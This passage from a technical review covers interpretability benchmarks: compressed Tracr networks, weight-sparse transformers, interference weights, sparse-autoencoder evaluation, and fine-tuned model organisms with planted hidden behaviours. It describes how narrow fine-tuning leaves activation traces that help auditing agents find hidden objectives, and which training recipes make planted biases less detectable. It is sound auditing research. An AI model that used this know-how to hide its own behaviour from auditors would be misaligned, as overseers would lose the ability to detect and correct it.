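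The answer also depends on what researchers use the neurons for. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the directions found by sparse autoencoders. This weakens the common assumption that circuits made of neurons must be too tangled to understand. But a circuit can contain few neurons even if each one does other things on other inputs, so the result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

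A comparison of benchmark and natural networks should therefore apply the same measure to both and name that measure. Three groups have built networks relevant to this comparison. Two added superposition or shared neurons to networks with known circuits, and the third trained networks to have less superposition and fewer shared neurons.

### Compressing Tracr's residual stream

Tracr's networks have no superposition, so Lindner and colleagues added some by keeping the compiled weights fixed and training a single matrix $W$ that compresses the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to $d$. The network applies $W$ whenever a layer writes to the stream and $W^{T}$ whenever a layer reads from it. The loss for $W$ is the unweighted sum of the error in the final output and the squared difference between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network.

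Frac_prevs needs only six dimensions instead of 14. At eight, the researchers examined how the directions of the original coordinates overlap:

| Original coordinates | In the compressed stream |
|---|---|
| Token is x; is_x; frac_prevs | Mostly separate dimensions |
| Token is a, b or c | Dropped |
| Positions | Overlapping directions |

This fits the toy model well. The program never has to distinguish a from b, so those coordinates have no importance. Each token has one position, so two position coordinates are never active at the same token and can share a dimension with little interference. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, gives a worse result because it keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the program uses it.

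In the compressed stream, the coordinate for the token x and the variable is_x also share part of their space, apparently because they carry the same information. The toy model leaves this out. Features in its basic experiments are independent, whereas the variables of a program usually depend on each other.

In the sorting example, compression makes the network more realistic but makes the program a less reliable description of it. The compressed network sorts almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the originals stays around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network appears to store it as a single number along one direction. Gradient descent produced this encoding even though it could change only one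 matrix and the loss penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. They could have given each layer its own matrix or trained other weights as well, but they expected that more freedom would make the program an even less reliable description of the network.

Several signs of the compiler also survive compression. The two unused layers of frac_prevs still add nothing to the stream, because multiplying zero by $W$ gives zero. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which had one nonzero entry, becomes $W^{T}W_{OV}W$, which has more than one but still has rank at most 1. Since the MLP weights are fixed, each hidden neuron keeps the role the compiler gave it, apart from some interference. The compressed network therefore has superposition in its residual stream but lacks the heavily polysemantic MLP neurons of a language model.

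### Several circuits in one MLP layer

Each InterpBench model learns all its weights by gradient descent but performs only one task, which its makers say leaves too few features for superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to solve this by training one transformer on several tasks whose circuits use the same MLP layers.

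They wrote four algorithms by hand. One checks whether a string of brackets is balanced, and another checks whether it has more opening than closing brackets. The other two work on strings of the letters a, b and c. Of these, one removes a letter that repeats the letter before it, and the other removes any letter that has appeared earlier. After checking that SIIT could train each circuit into a transformer separately, they combined them:

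1. A token at the start of each input gives the number of the task, and padding makes all inputs equally long.
2. One attention head has the job of reading the task number.
3. Every task has its own attention heads, but circuits for different tasks can run through the same MLP layer.
4. SIIT trains a new transformer to follow all the circuits at once.

Interchange interventions between tasks can give an algorithm tokens it has no rule for. For example, if the base input is a string of letters and the source input a string of brackets, swapping in the source's task number makes the bracket algorithm run on letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones that the task allows. This keeps the training well defined, but part of the answer key then depends on an arbitrary convention.

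They could have forced different tasks to use the same neurons, but they wanted polysemanticity to arise from training, as it does in natural networks. They describe the models as "hopefully polysemantic" because they ran out of time to check whether it had arisen, and they did not train any sparse autoencoders on the models.

Two tasks can share an MLP layer without sharing neurons. SIIT swaps the output of the whole layer, so it doesn't test whether the tasks use the same neurons or separate ones. The toy model gives reasons to expect either. The two tasks never occur in the same input, so their features would hardly interfere if they shared neurons. But the tasks are simple, and sharing has no benefit if the layer has enough neurons for every task. Some neurons might still become polysemantic by chance.

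Researchers could test this by ablating neurons one at a time and measuring the change in accuracy on each task. A neuron that matters for two tasks is not necessarily polysemantic. Both bracket tasks depend on the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a neuron that tracks this difference would serve both while representing one feature. A bracket task and a letter task would make a better pair. Repeating the test with narrower MLP layers would show whether a shortage of neurons increases sharing.

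Anders and Garriga-Alonso also point out that if a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features in one of these models, the autoencoder might have missed them, or SIIT might have failed to put them there. The answer key can't settle which, because it specifies which layer performs each step but not how the layer represents it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed training so that fewer neurons would be polysemantic. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every optimiser step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the fraction of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most points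 in the network.

With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels) that could still perform it with every other node fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

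The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, so a researcher can inspect everything else they do.

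In a second task, the model counts how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that both kinds of model share at least part of the mechanism.

These models fall between naturally trained and compiled ones, because their training constrains how they compute but nobody chose their algorithms. Training them also produces exact zeros, so the zeros that make up 96% of the two attention matrices in frac_prevs don't prove that a compiler wrote the weights. Repeated values are better evidence of compilation, because setting small weights to zero doesn't make the remaining ones equal. Kurtosis is again ambiguous. Making the weights sparser raises the kurtosis of the residual stream, which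 Gao and colleagues use as a sign of sparser and more readable activations, but in ordinary language models high kurtosis often comes from massive activations.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Some neurons also remain polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The researchers suggest that either a little superposition is useful to the model or the models are still too narrow.

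### Are the small circuits the real ones?

Small circuits are good evidence of readable mechanisms only if the full model uses them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then tested whether the search for small circuits could find something that was not there.

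In one test, the task was to predict "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy, a nonsensical rule that no model would have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy. An ordinary task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the last word refers to the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed using only the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have used the first name. Individual nodes also changed roles. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the isolated circuit but not in the full model.

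Drori concludes that the search procedure is flawed and says little can be learned from his results about sparse training itself. He used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits in his models, but acknowledges that the mean ablation used by Gao and colleagues might have given more faithful ones. His results still weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, since a search that can find a circuit for a meaningless task may also find one that is too small for a real task.

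### Reading individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) interpret single weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python rule that describes those places. A rule might be "the current token is *import* or *from*".

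They then test the rule by restoring the weight only where it applies. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss when the weight is active only where rule $f$ holds, the recovery is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must recover no more than 0.25. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules reliably met these criteria on ten further samples of text.

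| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable on ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one has about six times as many reliably readable weights, not counting the zeros. Testing an explanation on the text that produced it can be misleading. In the first column, 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m seemed readable, but almost none were.

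The gap exists partly because a neuron in a dense model has far more input weights, so removing one changes little, and a tiny effect is hard to describe reliably. A low score for a dense model therefore doesn't show that its neurons are unreadable. Even 15% is a minority of weights, but the true share of readable weights may be higher because the rules can refer only to tokens and not to meaning.

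A readable neuron can also have inputs with narrower roles. In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron that fires on numbers has nine nonzero input weights, some of which respond specifically to numbers with one, two or three digits. Whether such a neuron has one meaning or several depends on how finely someone divides the inputs, and other measures of polysemanticity have the same problem.

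### Interference weights

Superposition affects connections as well as neurons. Suppose a network should connect each of the five features in the pentagon to its own output, and the outputs use the same five directions as the features. Only five of the 25 possible connections between features and outputs are wanted, but the overlaps between directions also create the other 20, with strengths of 0.31 or −0.81. Researchers call such unwanted connections interference weights.

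Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for interference weights in a real network in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Through that stream it has to connect 4,096 input tokens to 4,096 possible output tokens, which makes 16.8 million direct connections. The two matrices that determine these connections have only about 2.1 million entries, so training can't set every connection independently.

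When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, it has to predict "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make the predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the network outweigh it, so it rarely matters.

The researchers expanded the whole network into 331 million connections of this kind, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the MLP neurons with more readable features. They then removed connections in order of their estimated effect on the output:

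| Connections removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The model's loss at the end of training was about 3.3 nats, so most connections aren't needed. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, 48% of connections reduced the loss at least slightly. Removing interference alone therefore doesn't produce a simple network, and the researchers suspect that choosing better features would help more than ranking connections better.

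*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by Leo Gao, says the main advantage of weight-sparse training is that it rules out interference weights. This holds if each neuron and each coordinate of the residual stream is itself a feature. Some nodes in weight-sparse models remain polysemantic, so some interference probably remains too.

The Anthropic model is a useful control for planted circuits because it is small and, like the InterpBench transformers, has no normalisation layers. Neither property prevents superposition. It differs from an InterpBench model in having to handle thousands of tokens with 256 dimensions, so a benchmark model of the same size could probably have interference weights if its task had enough features.

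Such a benchmark would be harder for methods that read circuits directly from the weights. In a Tracr network, every nonzero weight comes from the program or the compiler, so listing the largest weights is a good start. In the Anthropic model, the same approach would rank "utions" first for "IN". Ranking connections by their effect on the output would instead put "T" and "E" first and "utions" far down.

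## Fine-tuned model organisms: natural statistics with a readable trace

A model organism starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, so it has most of the natural statistics that compiled and planted networks lack. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining and usually changes the weights only slightly, so the organism keeps nearly all of its base model's weight spectrum and should keep the massive activations and polysemantic neurons too. A realism check of the finished network alone would probably find nothing unusual. Fine-tuning leaves its trace in the difference between the organism and its base model, which researchers can compute when they have both.

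### What a low-rank update does to the spectrum

Many model organisms come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns an update made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the update has rank at most $r$. The factor $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, unrelated to the tail exponent. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, training sets 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

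A 4 × 4 example shows the effect on the singular values. Let $W_0$ have 4, 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the update add 2.5 to every entry. This update has rank 1 because it is a column of four ones times a row of four 2.5s.

| Singular values | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After | 12.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

One large value appears at the top, and each of the others lies between two of the old ones. In general, an update of rank $r$ can change the number of singular values above any threshold by at most $r$. With $r = 16$ and 4,096 singular values, that is at most 0.4% of them, however large the update is, so a histogram of the whole spectrum would barely change.

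The new value's direction is easier to recognise. In the example, its cosine similarity with the four old singular vectors lies between 0.43 and 0.58, so it matches none of them well. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all the old ones would have a similarity of only 1/64 with each. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues call such a direction an intruder dimension in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024). They count the top singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix whose similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

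They applied the test to the ten largest singular vectors of each matrix in versions of LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics or code. LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, but the mathematics model had none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, almost never produced any and instead made small changes to the existing singular vectors and values.

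Intruder dimensions also do some harm. In a model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 256, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the singular value of the top intruder in each matrix by 0.3. This reversed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language modelling and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction of similar size made the language modelling damage worse.

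An intruder dimension is evidence of low-rank fine-tuning, not of a planted behaviour, since models fine-tuned on ordinary mathematics and code have them too. It would also be hard to find without the base weights. Large pretrained models tend to have heavy-tailed spectra with no clear edge, so one more large singular value would not stand out.

### How to compute and read an activation difference

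A weight update can shift activations by nearly the same amount on every input. If one part of the update is $b\,a^{T}$, it adds $b\,(a \cdot h)$ to the layer's output for a token vector $h$. When $a \cdot h$ is about 2 for all texts, this part adds about $2b$ to every output.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found constant shifts of this kind in many model organisms, though they don't know which mechanism produces them. They ran each organism and its original model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and subtracted one residual stream from the other at the middle layer:

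$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{ft}} - h_j^{\text{base}}.$$

Here $j$ is the token's position, and they used only the first five positions. They then averaged $\delta_j$ over all the passages, which removes most of what depends on the particular text. If that part varies independently between passages, averaging over 10,000 passages makes it about 100 times smaller than it typically is in a single passage, while a constant shift stays the same.

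The average difference is a vector of a few thousand numbers, so researchers use three methods to turn it into readable text. The logit lens treats the difference as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens the model would predict from it. Patchscope uses a prompt in which several words each appear twice with an arrow in between, so that the model continues the pattern of repeating a word. Researchers insert the difference vector at the last token, and the model's next prediction shows what the vector represents. Steering adds a scaled copy of the vector at every token while the organism answers ordinary questions.

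None of the three methods requires knowledge of the fine-tuning data. Patchscope gave the clearer word lists, and at the best position between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the list began with "stocks", "these", "options" and "investments". Another organism had learned a preference for cats from number sequences alone. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer was about cat coffee. The difference can therefore reveal what a model learned even when the training data look unrelated.

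### How much the trace helped an auditing agent

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and the remaining one was the cat-loving model.

An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each organism had been trained to do. Some versions of the agent received the word lists and steered answers, while others received only ordinary answers to the same 20 questions. Some could also send prompts to the organism and the original model. A language model then graded each description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact organisms, a description had to identify the general topic to earn a 2 and include specific facts to score higher.

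| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace therefore helped far more than 50 extra prompts did. It usually revealed the topic, but much less often the details. It made little difference for the word-guessing organisms, whose game is obvious to anyone who talks to them.

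These scores would be a poor guide to how well the same agent audits a model whose problem came from broad training. The agent succeeded largely because the fine-tuning topic showed up in the organism's activations on unrelated text, and that effect depends on how the makers trained the organism.

### Overfitting to a shared topic

Minder and colleagues propose overfitting as the explanation. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can predict all of them slightly better by representing "baking" at all times. Training doesn't penalise this, because no document is about anything else.

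To test the idea, they removed the shift and measured the effect on the loss. They replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

Suppose $\bar\delta$ points along the first of two coordinates, the organism's activation is (3, 1), and the original model's is (1, 2). The result is (1, 1), which takes its first coordinate from the original model and its second from the organism.

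The replacement made three small false-fact models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if they had overfit. It made Gemma 3 1B slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect, apparently because fine-tuning had changed that model so much that inserting any of the original activations disturbed it. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for the Qwen and Llama models but incomplete for Gemma.

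The test needs the original model. Mean ablation and interchange interventions within the organism would miss the shift, as they miss any constant.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If the shared topic causes the trace, adding documents on other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in up to 80,000 passages of general web text. Even 4,000 passages reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 passages, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Steered answers were hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones when 80,000 were added.

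In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with only 4,000 added passages, but the model's false beliefs also weakened, so the weaker trace may partly reflect weaker behaviour. The two other models kept more of their false beliefs, though relevant words never quite disappeared from the lists for Qwen3 1.7B. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the beliefs.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the intended behaviour. They also caution that removing this trace doesn't rule out others.

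### Two measures of naturalness

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) turned the activation trace into a score and added a second score for written reasoning. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measured difference from the base model.

To measure reasoning naturalness, Wang and colleagues have the organism and its base model solve school mathematics problems step by step. They keep only problems that both models get right, so the final answers can't reveal which model is the organism. A language model judge sees some labelled pairs of solutions and then has to identify which model wrote a new one. If it is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is $2(1 - d)$, capped at 1. The score is 1 if the judge does no better than guessing ($d = 0.5$) and 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time.

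To measure activation naturalness, they compute the average difference as Minder and colleagues did and read 20 tokens per position with Patchscope. The score is 1 minus the fraction of these tokens that a judge considers relevant to the fine-tuning objective.

They first applied the measures to Pando, an existing collection of organisms based on Gemma 2 2B. Each organism recommends for or against buying a car by following a hidden rule. Pando's makers trained the organisms with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate target answers. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The table gives the range of averages across rules of different complexity. The rows with added data use only one organism per level of complexity.

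| Training | Judge's accuracy on reasoning | Relevant tokens in activations | Loss of chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (as released) | 76–78% | 0.7–2.7% | 10–20% |
| DPO | 53–58% | 0.3–0.9% | 5–8% |
| SFT with chat data | 97–99% | 0.2–1.2% | 19–23% |
| SFT with web text | 96–98% | 1.1–3.2% | 37–38% |

The two measures detect different things. The released organisms have almost no readable trace in their activations, but the judge can usually recognise their reasoning. Adding ordinary data, the remedy for the activation trace, made the reasoning almost perfectly recognisable.

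### Training recipes for biased medical models

Wang and colleagues also built their own organisms by training Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. Some diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis regardless of the evidence, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. The training data included cases without the relevant patient group, so that the organisms would learn to show the bias only for that group. Of 603 candidates, 163 did this reliably enough to qualify.

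All the organisms used LoRA with rank 16. Besides SFT and DPO, the recipes included adding an equal amount of chat data and merging the result with the base model. Merging takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights,

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{target}},$$

which for LoRA simply multiplies the update by $q$. The table shows reasoning naturalness and accuracy on general medical questions, both relative to the base model.

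| Recipe | Reasoning: age / race / gender | Medical accuracy: age / race / gender |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.79 |
| SFT with chat data | 0.80 / 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.86 / 0.96 |
| DPO | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.99 / 0.96 |
| DPO with chat data | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.98 |
| DPO with merging | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.98 / 0.97 |

DPO preserved medical accuracy much better than SFT did. Wang and colleagues suspected this was because DPO penalises departures from the base model, but adding such a penalty to SFT didn't reproduce the advantage. For every bias, merging had the best average across their five measures, but it beat plain DPO by only 0.003 to 0.012 and often removed the bias. Among the race organisms, 14 of 18 DPO candidates passed the behaviour test, compared with 24 of 90 merged ones. Mild merging seems to preserve the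 bias, since multiplying the update by 0.8 in one age-bias organism left the bias as strong as before.

Merging is similar to shrinking intruder dimensions, except that it scales the whole update. Scaling down only the intruder dimensions in a model organism might preserve more of the behaviour, and would show whether those dimensions contribute to the unnatural reasoning.

Chat data lowered reasoning naturalness in all six comparisons. Formatting seems to have affected the judge's scores. After training with one chat collection, the DPO organisms used bullet lists in 11.1% of their solutions, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Models trained on the chat data alone, with no medical bias, scored 0.81 to 0.86. Ordinary chat training therefore lowers the score about as much as chat training combined with the bias. A low score shows that the model's style has changed, which also happens in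 realistic training.

Activation naturalness averaged at least 0.989 for every recipe and bias, so chat data was not needed to restore it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data by default. This conflicts less than it seems with the advice of Minder and colleagues, because the organisms differ. The false-fact models learned to predict whole documents on one topic, while the medical models learned only which answer to choose. A model trained only on its choice of answer gains little from representing a topic all the time.

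The scoring also differs. Minder and colleagues reported the most revealing of the five positions, and their grader also saw the most frequent words in the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues counted relevant tokens across the candidates and gave their judge only a short description of the objective. Both changes would tend to lower the count, so the near-perfect scores don't prove that the medical organisms have no trace.

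A more natural organism isn't necessarily harder to audit. In the medical collection, neither naturalness measure correlated significantly with auditing success after Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, perhaps because nearly all the activation scores were close to 1. In another collection of 19 organisms, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Careless fine-tuning may therefore make a behaviour harder to find with one method and easier to find with another.

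### Real problems can also come from narrow training

The trace is not always an artefact, because a natural model with the same problem may have it too. A company might fine-tune a model on a narrow set of financial documents and give it an unwanted behaviour without noticing. The resulting model could have the same kind of trace as a model organism, and an auditor who had the model from before fine-tuning would be right to use the trace.

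Minder and colleagues compared narrow fine-tuning with broader kinds. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Adapting a model to a whole domain, which is closer to what companies do, left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning, though it was still partly readable. They conclude that the strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning.

They also compared ten false-fact organisms with the versions of their models from before chat training. The difference included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts, yet the agent identified the fine-tuning objective about as well as before. In these organisms, the narrow data evidently left a much stronger trace than the far broader chat training.

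The reply works for problems that emerge from broad training, such as a habit of flattery learned from many kinds of feedback. An organism with a strong trace would make those problems look too easy to find. The reply works less well for specialised models, and the intermediate result for domain training suggests that realism is a matter of degree. A benchmark for auditing specialised models could reasonably keep some trace, provided the trace is about as strong as those in models fine-tuned for real uses.

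The order of training matters too. Makers of model organisms usually add the narrow data last, while a developer might follow it with broad training. Mixing narrow and broad data weakens the trace, but this doesn't show whether later broad training would erase an existing one. Researchers could test this by giving an organism further chat training and measuring the trace and the planted behaviour at regular intervals.

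## How a method can score by reading an artefact

A method reads an artefact when its benchmark score depends on a property that marks the planted circuit but plays no part in the mechanism. Compiled and planted networks can make a method look better than it is, much as the activation trace in narrowly fine-tuned model organisms makes an auditing agent look better than it is.

Researchers can test whether a method relies on an artefact by changing the artefact and the mechanism separately. If it does, its score falls when they remove the artefact but keep the mechanism, and stays high when they destroy the mechanism but keep the artefact. In the compiled frac_prevs network, for example, two of the four layers are unused and contain only zeros. Ranking the layers by weight norm therefore puts both circuit layers first, which gives an AUROC of 1. Shuffling the weights within each circuit layer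 would break the program without changing the norms, so the ranking would still score 1.

Published work on compiled networks and sparse autoencoders contains several cases that nearly fit this definition. For SIIT networks, the problem is so far only a possibility.

### Recovering programs from Tracr weights

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to translate compiled weights back into RASP. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one with Tracr. Their decompiler receives every weight matrix, labelled with its shape, position and role, and writes the program one piece at a time. They tested it on 1,000 further programs, once with the correct preceding pieces supplied at each step and once with its own earlier output instead.

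| Result | Correct program so far | Its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% equivalent programs, taking the best figure from each column. The right-hand column matters more because someone with an unknown network has no correct program to supply.

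Thurnherr and Riesen attribute this success to the simple form of Tracr's weights. They note that trained weights are dense and unstructured by comparison, and they did not try the decompiler on any trained network. The regularities it uses do encode the program, so the scores fairly measure how well it decompiles Tracr models, but they are not evidence that it could decompile trained transformers.

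Some of the exact matches may also come from memorised training programs. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the collection, about 5% were duplicates and about 60% computed the same function as another program. The share of test programs with a duplicate among the 533,000 training programs could well be higher than 5%. Removing those programs from the test set would show how much of the 26% remains.

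### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because researchers often judge them by how well they reconstruct activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark that separates reconstruction from the recovery of true features. It contains no neural network. A program generates each activation vector directly from a known list of features:

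$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in 768-dimensional space, $c_i$ is its strength, which is usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. Some features tend to be active together, and many form hierarchies, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents (dictionary entries) on these vectors and scored them on three metrics. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that an SAE reconstructs. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true features they are matched with. The F1 score combines precision and recall to measure how accurately each latent detects its best-matching feature.

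Most SAEs calculate all their latents in one step, but a Matching Pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time. It finds the dictionary direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats with the remainder. These SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five types tested, but poor MCC and F1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. As the overlap grew, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, but their MCC and F1 fell. Explained variance fell for every other type of SAE. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the overlap between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

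In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, features 1 and 3 add up to about 0.62 times the direction of feature 2 when both have a value of 1. Even with the five true directions as its dictionary, Matching Pursuit would choose feature 2 and reconstruct the activation perfectly, although feature 2 is absent. Other SAEs can make this mistake too, but Matching Pursuit has more chances to make it because each further step fits whatever remains of the activation.

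This case only partly meets the definition. Natural networks also have superposition, so overlapping features are not unique to the benchmark. The problem is using reconstruction as the score, and checking against the answer key exposed it. Even the best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88 against that key, whereas ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

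### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even wider gap between reconstruction and recovery. They combined 3,200 known features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and average number of active latents. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered 7–9%, and almost all the features those three recovered were among the most frequent.

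When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. A method can therefore get a high reconstruction score whether it finds nearly all of the features or almost none.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used baselines in their second experiment. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions. They trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with one of these parts frozen at its random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The table shows some of their results. Sparse probing measures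 how well a single latent can detect a concept such as the language of a text, and causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact without disturbing others.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing (chance: 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

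Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen version comes close, but it is hardly a random baseline, because it has plenty of room to learn. Its encoder trains freely, and a direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

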